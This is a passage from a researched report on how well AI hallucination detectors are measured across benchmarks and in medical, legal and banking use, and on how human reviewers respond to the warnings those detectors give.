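The fine-tuned detector was almost perfect on injected errors but missed 30% of the natural ones in RAGTruth and about 23% of those in TRIVIA+. Chen and colleagues plotted the answers by content and found that HaluEval's wrong answers formed a separate group, while natural errors were mixed in with sound answers. The detector had probably learned to recognize how GPT-3.5 Turbo writes when asked for a wrong answer, which doesn't help it catch the unintentional errors that occur in a hospital.

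The judge's recall and false-alarm rate were similar on all three sets. Its F1 was lower on RAGTruth mainly because only about 18% of the test answers there contained a hallucination, compared with half in HaluEval. This suggests that injected errors inflate a detector's scores most when it has trained on errors made in the same way, and are not easy for detectors in general. When a vendor uses altered text for both training and testing, buyers should ask whether the errors were made in the same way. This matters less in Amazon's test, because the LLM judges were not trained on its altered answers.

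Chen and colleagues also tested SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with other sampled answers. With samples from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its F1 was 0.869 on HaluEval but only 0.346 on RAGTruth, where flagging every answer would have scored about 0.30. The test used only three samples per answer, from a different model than the one that wrote the answer, so SelfCheckGPT might do better with more samples from the original model. Chen and colleagues also chose the thresholds for SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned detector on the test data itself, which somewhat inflates their scores. The judge had the highest F1 on TRIVIA+ even without this advantage.

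### Long sources

TRIVIA+ includes sources of up to 94,000 characters, or perhaps 15,000 words. Chen and colleagues report that every detector did worse when the source was longer than 5,000 characters:

| | Source under 1,000 characters | Source over 5,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge: F1 | 0.712 | 0.621 |
| Fine-tuned detector: F1 | 0.725 | 0.504 |
| Answers with a hallucination | 40.0% | 27.8% |

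Hallucinations were rarer with longer sources (last row), which by itself lowers F1. If the judge had kept the same recall and false-alarm rate at every length, its F1 would still have fallen from about 0.73 to 0.64. That is essentially the whole fall, so these figures are not good evidence that long sources made the judge less accurate.

Prevalence explains less than half of the fall for the fine-tuned detector. Its training may explain part of the rest, since Chen and colleagues left out the longest 16% of the examples. A hospital that plans to use a trained classifier on long records should therefore ask how long the classifier's training documents were.

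### How often human labels are wrong

Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators over two rounds to label TRIVIA+ and checked their work, but individual annotators were still right only about 77% of the time. When two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time. Agreement among three annotators was 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A perfect detector would appear only about 77% accurate if it were scored against one annotator's labels. Chen and colleagues therefore collected up to six labels for each item and took the majority.

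Other projects report far better agreement. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), agreement between two annotators ranged from 0.94 to 0.98 on a similar scale. They had verified answers to compare with, whereas TRIVIA+'s annotators had to search a source that could run to thousands of words. A nurse who checks an AI summary against a patient's record also has to search a source, which is the harder task.

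Labels can be incomplete even when agreement is high, because two annotators can overlook the same error. According to the technology writer Greyling, RAGTruth's two annotators agreed on 91.8% of answers. When other researchers rechecked 408 of those answers, the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, then reviewed RAGTruth's whole test set. They had a language model check every answer, and two of them reviewed the cases where it disagreed with the original label, about 58% of the total. The new labels contain 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as the originals. If that ratio applies to whole answers, the share that contain a hallucination rises from about 35% to nearly 60%.

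Yu and colleagues had a stake in the result because they were testing their own detector. They kept the original label wherever the language model agreed with it, although a spot check of 70 such cases found more than 98% correct. The nearly tenfold rise in the smaller set came from a separate review, so their work is not the only evidence that RAGTruth misses many errors.

The table shows how three detectors did on the new labels.

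| Detector | Recall, 408 answers | Recall, full test set | Precision, full test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara's HHEM | 26.9% | 60.8% | 89.4% |
| LettuceDetect | 23.3% | 54.5% | 90.7% |
| Yu and colleagues' own | 71.8% | 92.0% | 78.1% |

Vectara's product missed nearly three-quarters of the faulty answers in the smaller set and about two-fifths in the larger one. The sets differ in content as well as labels, because only the larger one includes text written from structured data.

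Missing labels also make detectors look worse than they are. If a detector flags a real error that the annotators overlooked, the benchmark counts the flag as a false alarm. FlowX's test used RAGTruth's original labels, so some of its roughly 1,120 false alarms may have been real errors.

Two other benchmarks of news summaries have similar problems. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on them and reviewed cases where the two models and the human label did not all agree. When both models contradicted the label, the two reviewers sided with the models 71% of the time on one benchmark and 87% on the other. But the reviewers had co-written the paper and could read the models' explanations before deciding, which may have swayed them. A fairer test would have hidden the explanations and the source of each verdict.

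### Labels written by language models

Human labels are expensive, so some benchmarks use labels from a language model instead. GPT-4 labelled the answers in *RAGBench* (2024), and Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model, labelled the newer answers that *LEMON* (2026) adds to RAGTruth. A manual check in *LEMON* found that most of Qwen's flags were right and that its usual mistake was to flag too much.

A detector and the labels used to score it may share the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues scored their detectors twice, once against human labels and once against labels from a language model. An LLM judge with three worked examples in its prompt had an F1 of 0.692 on the human labels and 0.929 on the model's, although its verdicts were the same both times.

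The language model's labels were right 74.9% of the time, exactly the accuracy of the plain LLM judge in the same study, and Chen and colleagues give the same prompt for both. The labels were therefore almost certainly that judge's verdicts, and the 0.929 mostly measures how often the judge agrees with a near-copy of itself. The fine-tuned detector, built on a different model, rose only from 0.663 to 0.708. A bank that uses the same model to label its test data and to detect hallucinations should expect a similarly inflated score.

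Newer models do not remove the problem. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) tested judges including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 on 900 answers that three models gave to general-knowledge questions. A person had labelled each answer as factually correct or not, using a short reference answer and, where necessary, outside sources. The judges worked under two instructions, one to treat anything not in the reference answer as a hallucination and the other to count only contradictions and false details.

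| Judge and instruction | Correct answers flagged (of 499) | Faulty answers missed (of 401) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, missing from reference | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4, contradicted or false | 76 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, missing from reference | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, contradicted or false | 54 | 58 |

With the first instruction, GPT-5.4 flagged three-quarters of the correct answers, usually because they added a true detail. Claude Opus 4.7 applied the same instruction much more loosely. Valjakka and colleagues point out that the strict reading may be the right one for summaries and RAG, where the source should support everything. A hospital might well want GPT-5.4's strictness for a discharge summary. Either way, it needs to decide what counts as an error before choosing a judge, then check a sample of the judge's labels by hand.

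### What happens when a system repairs what it flags

Some products use a detector's flags to correct the text. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a system of this kind and tested it on RAGTruth with the original labels. It worked in three steps:

1. A fine-tuned Llama 2 13B model read 2,700 answers and flagged 916 of them.
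2. Software split the flagged answers into 7,926 claims, and a verifier, Qwen 2.5 32B, estimated whether the source supported each claim.
3. The system repaired every claim that scored below 0.5. Mulakkayala and colleagues compared deleting the claim, replacing it with text from the source, and having a model rewrite it.

One draft answer read, "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source supported the possible 15-year prison term but not the arrest date. Deletion removed both details, while replacement and rewriting kept the prison term. Replacement could also go wrong, as in a restaurant description where it swapped a claim about the ambience for a complaint about the menu.

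The verifier caught 85.8% of the unsupported claims, but only 40.1% of its flags were correct according to RAGTruth's labels. As a result, the system edited 83.5% of the flagged answers that RAGTruth lists as free of errors. Deletion removed about a quarter of the text in those answers. In a clinical note, an unjustified edit could delete the record of a real allergy. Some of the edits may have been justified, because RAGTruth's annotators missed many errors, but Mulakkayala and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot settle this.

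The opening step also missed 203 of the 943 faulty answers, or 22%, and the system never tried to repair those. Even if every attempted repair had succeeded, 7.5% of all the answers would still have been faulty, down from 35%. The repairs were not flawless, because the verifier missed 171 of the 1,206 unsupported claims it could have caught. Any product that corrects only flagged text, such as Vectara's corrector, likewise leaves missed errors in place, so a buyer should ask for the error rate across all answers.

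The benefit of the repairs is also hard to measure. Mulakkayala and colleagues had three language models judge the 916 answers before and after the repairs. Deletion reduced the share of answers with a hallucination by 39 percentage points according to one judge, 26 according to another and 4 according to the third. All three ranked deletion ahead of rewriting, but deletion kept 64% of the text, while rewriting kept 80%. A system can lower its measured hallucination rate just by deleting more, so the buyer also needs to know how much correct information remains.

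### Medical, financial and legal benchmarks

MedHallu, a medical benchmark, takes questions and correct answers from a dataset based on published research. As *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) explains, a language model then writes a similar but wrong answer to each question, and an automated process checks it. The benchmark rates each item easy, medium or hard by how many of three other models fail to detect the error. In the 1,000-item version, 408 items are rated hard.

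MedHallu's errors are therefore injected, and a detector trained on them could learn the writing style of wrong answers, as the fine-tuned detector did on HaluEval. The grades also reflect what was difficult for those three models, so many of the "hard" items may be easy for a newer model. MedHallu does test whether a model can recognise a plausible medical falsehood, but research questions are quite unlike a patient's record, with its abbreviations, copied text and changing prescriptions.

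Benchmarks that use patient records often don't test whether a detector can catch a wrong answer. *Med-HEAL* (2026) describes EHRNoteQA, which tests whether a model can answer questions that draw on several of a patient's notes. Clinicians checked the questions and answers.

PlaceboBench, a set of answers about medicines, is closer to what a hospital needs because its errors are natural and people labelled them. Blue Guardrails ranked its own product first on this benchmark.

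PHANTOM, a finance benchmark, uses passages from annual reports, fund prospectuses and other documents filed with the US securities regulator. According to *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026), detectors did worse on PHANTOM as the surrounding text grew longer, and fine-tuning a small model on similar data helped substantially. But 81.3% of the errors in PHANTOM are misrepresentations of what the filing states, and reviewers noted that few replace one name with another. A good score on PHANTOM is therefore weak evidence that a detector will notice a figure attributed to the wrong subsidiary.

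*K-FinHallu* (2026) introduces a Korean benchmark for financial chatbots that covers whole conversations. A customer may ask about two loans and then about the fee on "that one", and the chatbot may answer for the wrong loan. A detector given only the last question and the answer could easily approve the mistake. The benchmark also includes questions that can't be answered from the documents, where the correct response is to say so.

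The study by Magesh and colleagues graded the answers of legal research tools, not the verdicts of detectors. A law firm could build a test for detectors in the same way, by grading a set of answers by hand and then running the detector on them.

### What a score tells a hospital or bank

Benchmarks are most useful for ruling products out. A detector that misses many naturally occurring errors in short public documents is unlikely to do well on long medical records. A good score is less informative because product rankings can change with the type of text, as they did for government reports in Quotient's test.

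The test answers also come from older models, which is another reason for caution. RAGTruth's question-answering set uses answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all released in 2023. The answers in TRIVIA+ and in Valjakka and colleagues' test come from models released by 2024. Jia and colleagues proposed a new detector in 2026, but still give a headline result for Llama 2 13B. In TRIVIA+, the large commercial model hallucinated in 18.4% of its answers and the two smaller models in more than 40%. A bank that uses a current model will probably see fewer errors than these benchmarks contain, and perhaps subtler ones.

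The bank or hospital therefore needs to test the detector on its own outputs, which is difficult when hallucinations are rare. Suppose a hospital labels 10,000 AI summaries, 200 of which contain a hallucination, and its reviewers are right 95% of the time. They will correctly label 190 of the 200 but also mark 490 sound summaries as hallucinated. A perfect detector would flag only the 200 real ones, so against these labels it would appear to have caught 190 of 680 hallucinations, a recall of 28%. The hospital can avoid most of this distortion by having two more people check each of the 680 marked summaries.

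At 2% prevalence, reviewers would have to read about 5,000 summaries to find 100 hallucinations. If the detector caught 82 of those 100, its true recall could be anywhere from about 73% to 88%. A hospital can save work by sampling more heavily where it expects errors, such as summaries of long records with many medication changes, but it must then use the prevalence in its ordinary work, not in the sample, to calculate how many flags will be false. It can also inject errors to test whether the detector catches mistakes that are too rare to collect, such as a tenfold overdose, as long as it reports those results separately.

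## Studies of products in use in medicine, law and finance

Outsiders who study a product in use usually see only the finished note or answer. They find the errors left after any checks inside the product, so their studies show which errors reach the user but not how well the detector works.

Suppose two AI scribes, programs that draft clinical notes from recorded consultations, each leave 20 errors in 1,000 notes. The first scribe's drafts contained 100 errors, of which its detector removed 80, while the second's contained 22, of which its detector removed 2. A reviewer who reads only the finished notes would rate the scribes equally, although the detectors' recall, the share of errors they catch, is 80% for the first and 9% for the second. To measure recall, researchers need the drafts from before the check, and someone has to look in them for errors the detector missed.

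### VeriFact and the clinicians who checked it

Chung and colleagues met both conditions when they tested VeriFact, their research system for checking clinical text. They took the records of 100 hospital patients from a public database and used two summaries of each stay, one by a clinician and one by Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model. They split the summaries into 13,290 statements, some whole sentences and some single claims. For each statement, VeriFact retrieves relevant facts from the patient's record, and the same Llama model checks whether they support it. One AI summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason a patient needed a breathing tube. The nursing notes gave the reason as a procedure, and VeriFact marked the statement "Not Supported".

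Three clinicians judged each statement, including those that VeriFact approved, so the study could count the errors VeriFact missed. The judging took 25 clinicians 1,618 hours in total, or nearly two and a half minutes per judgement. The majority verdict became the final label, and extra physicians settled 478 statements on which the three disagreed.

Chung and colleagues report that VeriFact agreed with the final labels up to 92.7% of the time, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%. They suggest that VeriFact therefore checks facts better than the average clinician. However, the first figure is for whole sentences and the second is for single claims. This table compares like with like for the AI-written summaries:

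| | Agreement between clinicians | VeriFact's best agreement with the final label |
|---|---|---|
| Single claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Whole sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |

The two columns still aren't directly comparable, because a mistake by either clinician lowers their agreement, while only VeriFact's own mistakes lower its score. If clinicians err independently, 88.5% agreement on single claims means each is right about 94% of the time. The same calculation gives about 92% for whole sentences. By that estimate, VeriFact did somewhat worse than a typical clinician on single claims and about as well on sentences.

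When most statements are accurate, agreement is also a poor measure of how many errors a product misses. In the paper's sample summary, VeriFact marked 27 of 30 statements as supported.

The clinicians agreed least about the statements most important for testing a detector, those that at least one of the three marked "Not Supported". There were 3,402 of these, and the average agreement between clinicians on them was only 31% to 34%. When two clinicians give the same verdict and the third gives another, only one of the three pairs agrees, which is 33%. The figures therefore suggest that all three rarely agreed a statement was unsupported. A clinician who alone chose "Not Supported" may have misread the record or found a line the other two overlooked. A majority vote overrules that clinician in both cases, so some of VeriFact's real misses could count as correct verdicts.

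VeriFact performed better when it retrieved more facts, and its performance was still improving at 50 facts, the most the hardware allowed. It did about equally well whether the facts came with dates or with relevance scores. Chung and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge made little use of information about time, which would be a serious weakness when checking the records of a patient whose dose had changed.

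Agreement was lower on the clinicians' own summaries, which drew on conversations and notes from outside the database. It was only about 79% even after Chung and colleagues merged the two negative verdicts, "Not Supported" and "Not Addressed". They warn that agreement on single claims could fall from 88.8% towards that level when clinicians edit an AI draft and add details they learned at the bedside. A hospital could avoid some of this drop by running the check before the clinician edits the draft, but the clinician's additions would then go unchecked.

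### Clinicians' reviews of AI-written notes

Studies of AI scribes mostly examine the whole product, so they give no recall figure for a built-in detector such as Abridge's.

The largest count comes from an experiment by Asgari and colleagues, who found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences. They rated 44% of these as major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. If major hallucinations occurred independently, about 12% of twenty-sentence notes would contain at least one. Asgari and colleagues also found an omission rate of 3.45%, which a detection layer could increase by deleting doubtful lines. These rates are averages across notes from 18 experimental configurations. A hospital uses only one configuration, and its rates could be well above or below these averages.

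*Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* used the same severity grades at a 290-bed hospital in Japan. It found 19 hallucinations, 10 of them major, and one omission, also major. Six of the hallucinations were fabrications, and five of those were major. With only 19 hallucinations, the true share of major ones could be anywhere from about 29% to 76%, which is compatible with Asgari and colleagues' 44%.

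Researchers can count errors most reliably when they know in advance what a clinical note should contain. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* used simulated medication histories to test an AI scribe that uses video as well as sound, and compared its output with a human scribe's record. Of 2,160 data points, the AI got 46 wrong, or about 2%. Ten were omissions and 36 were incorrect entries, including nine wrong dates of birth. The AI recorded one drug's strength as 160 mg instead of 145 mg and listed a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies.

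In real clinics, the people who use an AI scribe usually also evaluate it. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes. Physicians evaluated 356 of the notes (4.7%) for hallucinations, omissions, bias and material that did not belong in the note. They rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if left uncorrected. A sample of 356 is large enough to measure common errors but not rare, dangerous ones. Even if the sample was random and contained no instance of a particular error, that error could still be present in about 60 of the 7,545 notes.

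The pilot also used the vendor's figure for how much of each note the physicians edited. This figure is easy to collect, but a physician may leave a note unedited because it is accurate or because they had no time to read it. Physicians also edit for style, so a heavily edited note may not have contained an error.

In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study of one medical group, clinicians audited a random selection of their own notes. They considered the scribe safe as long as somebody reviewed every note before submitting it, because hallucinations and omissions were infrequent but did occur. Clinicians know best what their patients said, but they may have forgotten some of it by the time of the audit, and they could easily miss an error they had already missed when signing the note.

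According to the study, independent validation is difficult because the vendors' models are proprietary. Outsiders cannot inspect the models, but a reviewer can still compare a recording with the finished note. The greater obstacles are probably obtaining patient consent, storing recordings and paying for a clinician's time.

Staff surveys are less precise. In an outpatient trial, 47% of the staff who answered a survey reported hallucinations, according to *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*. A fifth of these, or about 9% of all respondents, said they occurred frequently. The hallucinations included medications, drug allergies and blood pressure readings that nobody had mentioned. One doctor said the scribe "jumped to conclusions that were not my own". Because the 47% is a share of staff, it doesn't show how many notes contained hallucinations.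 A clinician who saw one hallucination in 500 notes counts the same as one who saw 20, and a clinician who missed every hallucination counts the same as one whose notes had none.

These differences in method help explain why published hallucination rates for medical summaries vary so widely. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of such summaries, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6%. It also cites Bednarczyk and colleagues' review of 30 studies, of which only two tested the system on data from an institution or population not involved in its development, and only one analysed the risk to patients. Because the rates vary so much, a hospital needs to look for a study that used similar notes and counted errors in the same unit.

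### The Stanford test of legal research tools

In 2023 and 2024, legal publishers promoted AI research tools as a safe alternative to chatbots that invented cases. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieving real documents cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, found that neither company had published evidence for its claims. They tested three of the tools in spring 2024.

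The researchers registered 202 questions publicly before running the test, so that they could not later drop any based on how well the tools answered them. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice. Seventy depended on jurisdiction or recent changes in the law. Thirty were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

People with legal expertise graded every answer by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it included a false claim or a claim that its cited source did not support. It counted as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or cited no authority for its main claims. A fourth evaluator regraded 48 answers without seeing the original grades and agreed with them on 85.4%.

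In this table, the last column is calculated from the others and leaves out the incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | About 45% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had about the same overall hallucination rate, but for different reasons. Ask Practical Law AI searched only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers and gave incomplete answers to more than three-fifths of the questions. When its answers were complete, they were wrong about as often as those of Westlaw's tool. As with Amazon's logic-based checks, a low rate of wrong answers can simply mean that the product gives few answers.

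Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. Longer answers have more room for false statements and take lawyers longer to check.

The rates do not measure how often the tools misled lawyers in daily work, because Magesh and colleagues chose the questions and included many on points where they expected AI to struggle, such as overruled cases and splits between courts. But hallucination rates were only slightly lower on the general research questions, so the hard questions do not explain most of the hallucinations. Because people graded every answer, Magesh and colleagues could count nearly all the errors in the answers displayed, but not those that LexisNexis's internal "checkpoints" had already removed. The study therefore gives no recall figure for the checkpoints.

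Many of the errors would be hard for a citation checker to catch. Magesh and colleagues print ten examples from Westlaw's tool, and none involves an invented case, so a checker that confirmed only that the cited authorities exist would pass all ten. One example describes the Supreme Court as establishing a rule in *Robers v. U.S.* when the court had decided the opposite. Another describes a Nebraska Supreme Court decision as reversing a US Supreme Court case, which is impossible on a question of federal law. Magesh and colleagues chose the examples as illustrations, so they do not show what share of all the errors such a checker would miss.

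One of Westlaw's safeguards may have made some errors harder to find. The tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it wrote the answer first, then added citations and left out any case that Westlaw's citator had marked with a red flag. If so, the safeguard removed the citation that would have alerted a lawyer but left the overruled rule in the answer. A firm testing a detection layer should therefore grade the final text as well as the detector's output.

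These results describe products from 2024. After the test, LexisNexis released a second-generation tool and told customers that its "promise is not perfection", although it still promised that all linked citations were free of hallucinations. Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to Westlaw's tool and granted it only after Magesh and colleagues published their first results, which covered the other two tools. A law firm choosing a product now would need a newer test. To evaluate a citation checker, it would need separate miss rates for invented cases, misdescribed rulings and overruled authority, because a checker could catch every invented case but miss almost all errors of the other two kinds.

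### A survey of finance professionals

The finance figure that drew headlines in September 2026 comes from a survey of what people believe. Macabacus, which sells software for building and checking financial models and presentations, ran the survey and announced the results in *62% of financial services professionals* (2026). *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports that 62% of respondents believed an AI-generated error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year.

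Both headlines overstate the survey's findings. The Macabacus headline mentions only clients, but the survey also counted errors that reached a manager inside the firm. Randall's headline presents what individual professionals believe as a fact about most firms. If 50 people at one bank all remembered the same mistake, the survey would count it 50 times.

Many respondents were also guessing. Randall reports that 46% of the 62% chose "probably, but no one noticed", which would be about 29% of all respondents. If the 46% is instead a share of all respondents, it makes up about three-quarters of the 62%. The other 38% were confident that no error had got through, but they would be just as confident if an error had gone unnoticed.

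Macabacus surveyed people from its user base of 75,000 but did not say in its announcement how many replied. People who had seen an AI error may have been more likely to respond. Macabacus also has an interest in the result, because it sells AI-powered review. It did not ask outsiders to inspect any documents, and an "AI-generated error" could be either a broken formula or a hallucination.

The answers about working practices are probably more reliable, since people know more about their own routines than about errors they never saw. Macabacus found that 23% of firms had what it calls comprehensive guardrails, which include accuracy checks and a structured review. Among people who used AI at least weekly, 36% worked at firms with no guardrails at all. Of all respondents, 85% spent at least half an hour checking AI-generated material before it went to a client, which suggests that people still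 do much of the detection in finance.

### Hong Kong's test programme for banks

Banking supervisors could in principle produce better evidence, because they can ask several banks to run tests and report the results. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the city's banking regulator, runs a sandbox in which banks try out generative AI under supervision. HKMA's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025) covers the sandbox's first 15 projects, from 10 banks.

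The banks tried several ways to reduce hallucinations. One built a grounding check into the instructions for its website chatbot. Others required the model to cite the document and paragraph behind each answer, so that customers and staff could check it. One bank set the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to between 0.1 and 0.3. A low temperature makes answers more consistent but not necessarily correct. HKMA describes careful prompting as "a mitigation, not a guarantee" and recommends combining it with other methods.

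The report lists hallucination rate as a suitable measure for chatbots, but the outcomes it highlights are user ratings and time savings. Users rated 86% of outputs favourably and considered more than 70% of AI-written credit assessments valuable references. Banks cut the time needed to prepare suspicious transaction reports by 30% to 80%. Like the star ratings that Abridge collects, these figures do not measure whether the outputs were correct.

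One bank trained a model to write reports for money-laundering investigations and scored the reports with BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how closely a text's wording matches a reference written by a person. Training on 1,000 examples raised both scores from below 0.02 to above 0.86, which the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) calls excellent performance. These scores are a poor test for hallucinations because a twenty-word sentence in which only the amount of money is wrong still shares 95% of its words with the correct version.

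Another bank used AI to decide whether two pieces of information referred to the same customer. The model sent uncertain cases to compliance experts, and the bank used their decisions to improve the model. This helps with uncertain cases, but the experts did not see the matches that the model got wrong with confidence, so the bank could not use their decisions to tell how many such errors there were.

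HKMA (2025) chose 27 projects from 20 banks for the sandbox's second group, which was to study how one AI system can manage the risks of another. Accuracy figures from the sandbox may be unrelated to hallucinations. For example, Ping An Digital Bank (2026) reported over 96% accuracy at the end of its project, which detected forged faces in customers' selfies.

*Hong Kong selects pilots for agentic AI sandbox* (Cheng, 2026) reports that a third round, run jointly with other financial regulators, has 36 projects from 30 institutions. *恒生兩個用例入選金管局GenA.I.沙盒++*, a report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, describes one of them, Hang Seng Bank's plan to test a detection layer. This "AI reviewer" checks the bank's chatbot answers before customers see them. In the first round, Hang Seng tested a system that extracts data for fraud investigations, and the data matched the reference more than 90% of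 the time. That test used synthetic cases and did not involve checking answers. The new test could produce a miss rate for a detection layer at a real bank, but only if people also review the answers that the AI reviewer approves.

### Estimating misses from the outputs that pass

None of these studies counted how many hallucinations a commercial detector missed in live use. A firm that runs a detector can estimate this, but not from its ordinary logs. Staff usually review only the outputs that the detector flags, so the logs include only the few misses that a customer or colleague happens to notice and report. These tend to be obvious or to have cost the customer money.

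Suppose a bank's chatbot drafts 100,000 answers in a month. The detector flags 4,000, and staff find that 1,000 of these contain a hallucination and 3,000 are false alarms. The other 96,000 go to customers. The detector caught all 1,000 hallucinations in the log, so a manager might report a recall of 100% and a hallucination rate of 1%.

To find the misses, the bank draws a random sample of 1,000 from the 96,000 answers that passed, and staff check each one against the source. They find six hallucinations. The estimate is then:

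misses = answers passed × (hallucinations in sample / sample size) = 96,000 × 6/1,000 = 576

recall = caught / (caught + misses) = 1,000 / 1,576 = 63%

The detector therefore missed more than a third of the hallucinations, and the true hallucination rate before the check was about 1.6%. This estimate is based on only six cases, so it has a wide margin of error. The table gives 95% ranges and shows how much a larger sample with the same error rate would narrow them.

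| Passed answers reviewed | Hallucinations found | Estimated misses in the month | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 576 (210 to 1,250) | 63% (44% to 83%) |
| 5,000 | 30 | 576 (390 to 820) | 63% (55% to 72%) |

Checking the larger sample would take more than 400 hours at five minutes per answer. The smaller one takes about 83 hours and is enough to show that the 100% figure was wrong. Finding no hallucinations in it would not prove that there were none, because up to about 290 could still have reached customers that month.

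A bank can get more from the same number of reviews by sampling more heavily where it expects misses, such as among answers that scored just above the threshold. Suppose 16,000 of the passed answers are in that group and 80,000 scored higher. Staff review 500 from each and find ten hallucinations in the first group and one in the second. The bank would estimate 320 misses in the first group and 160 in the second, or 480 in total. It has to calculate each group separately, because pooling the reviews and applying 11 errors per 1,000 to all 96,000 answers would give 1,056, more than twice the correct estimate.

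The result also depends on how many hallucinations the reviewers notice. If they noticed only 80% of those in the original sample of 1,000, the six they found imply about 720 misses instead of 576. Reviewers may read less carefully when they know the detector has approved an answer, so the bank should mix in some flagged answers and hide the detector's verdicts. If the layer rewrites answers, reviewers need to see the version the customer received.

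## Experiments on how people respond to warnings and to their absence

Reading an answer less carefully because a detector has approved it is a form of automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, defines automation bias as the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. Researchers first described this bias in aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* explains that it includes both following wrong advice and failing to act because the system gave no prompt.

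A detection layer could weaken human review in two ways. Reviewers who see many false alarms may start to dismiss warnings, including correct ones. This alarm fatigue is a real risk when hallucinations are rare and most flags are false. Reviewers may also assume that text without a warning is correct, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. A participant in a test of *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), a tool that highlights dubious passages on web pages, said that people might assume the rest of the page was fine. *SpanUQ* (2026), which describes a detector that marks uncertain phrases, warns of the same problem, especially with errors that a model repeats in every sample.

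The evidence for the implied truth effect is mixed. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images, found that the labels also affected how people judged unlabeled claims. It cites an earlier experiment with news headlines that found no such effect.

### Professionals who receive wrong advice

Most experiments with doctors test how they respond to wrong advice, not to errors that a detector missed. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and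 45.5%. The experiment had no group without suggestions, so part of each gap may exist because correct suggestions helped.

Pathologists were harder to mislead. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue image was above 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assisted assessments, they abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice 38 times (7%) and corrected a wrong one after right advice 29 times. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those with right advice, so the rate for wrong advice alone must be higher. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate.

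In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them an AI answer linked to passages from guidelines and textbooks. The physicians judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer and could then change their own answers. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

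In 48 cases the physician had started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one. When none of the passages seemed to support the AI's answer, physicians kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one passage seemed to support it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the passages at random, so the questions with convincing passages may have been harder. The result is still worrying for a firm that uses a groundedness detector, because such a detector is also most likely to approve a false answer when it appears to have support.

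Training does not seem to stop physicians from being misled by AI errors. NEJM Clinician reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose suggestions had no errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a study of 223 health professionals, which found that wrong AI advice reduced accuracy below the level reached without advice.

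Bad advice may harm novices even when good advice does little to help them. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) divided 111 medical students into three groups, which received correct, misleading or no AI explanations. Misleading explanations significantly lowered accuracy, but correct ones did not significantly raise it. According to EndoAI (2026), the students without explanations answered only 21% of the questions correctly, so they had little knowledge to help them resist a plausible argument.

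One trial in real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help with notes by those who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which suggests that the physicians were not copying the chatbot's assessments. The comparison does not show whether they would have noticed an error.

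### General warnings, highlights and sources

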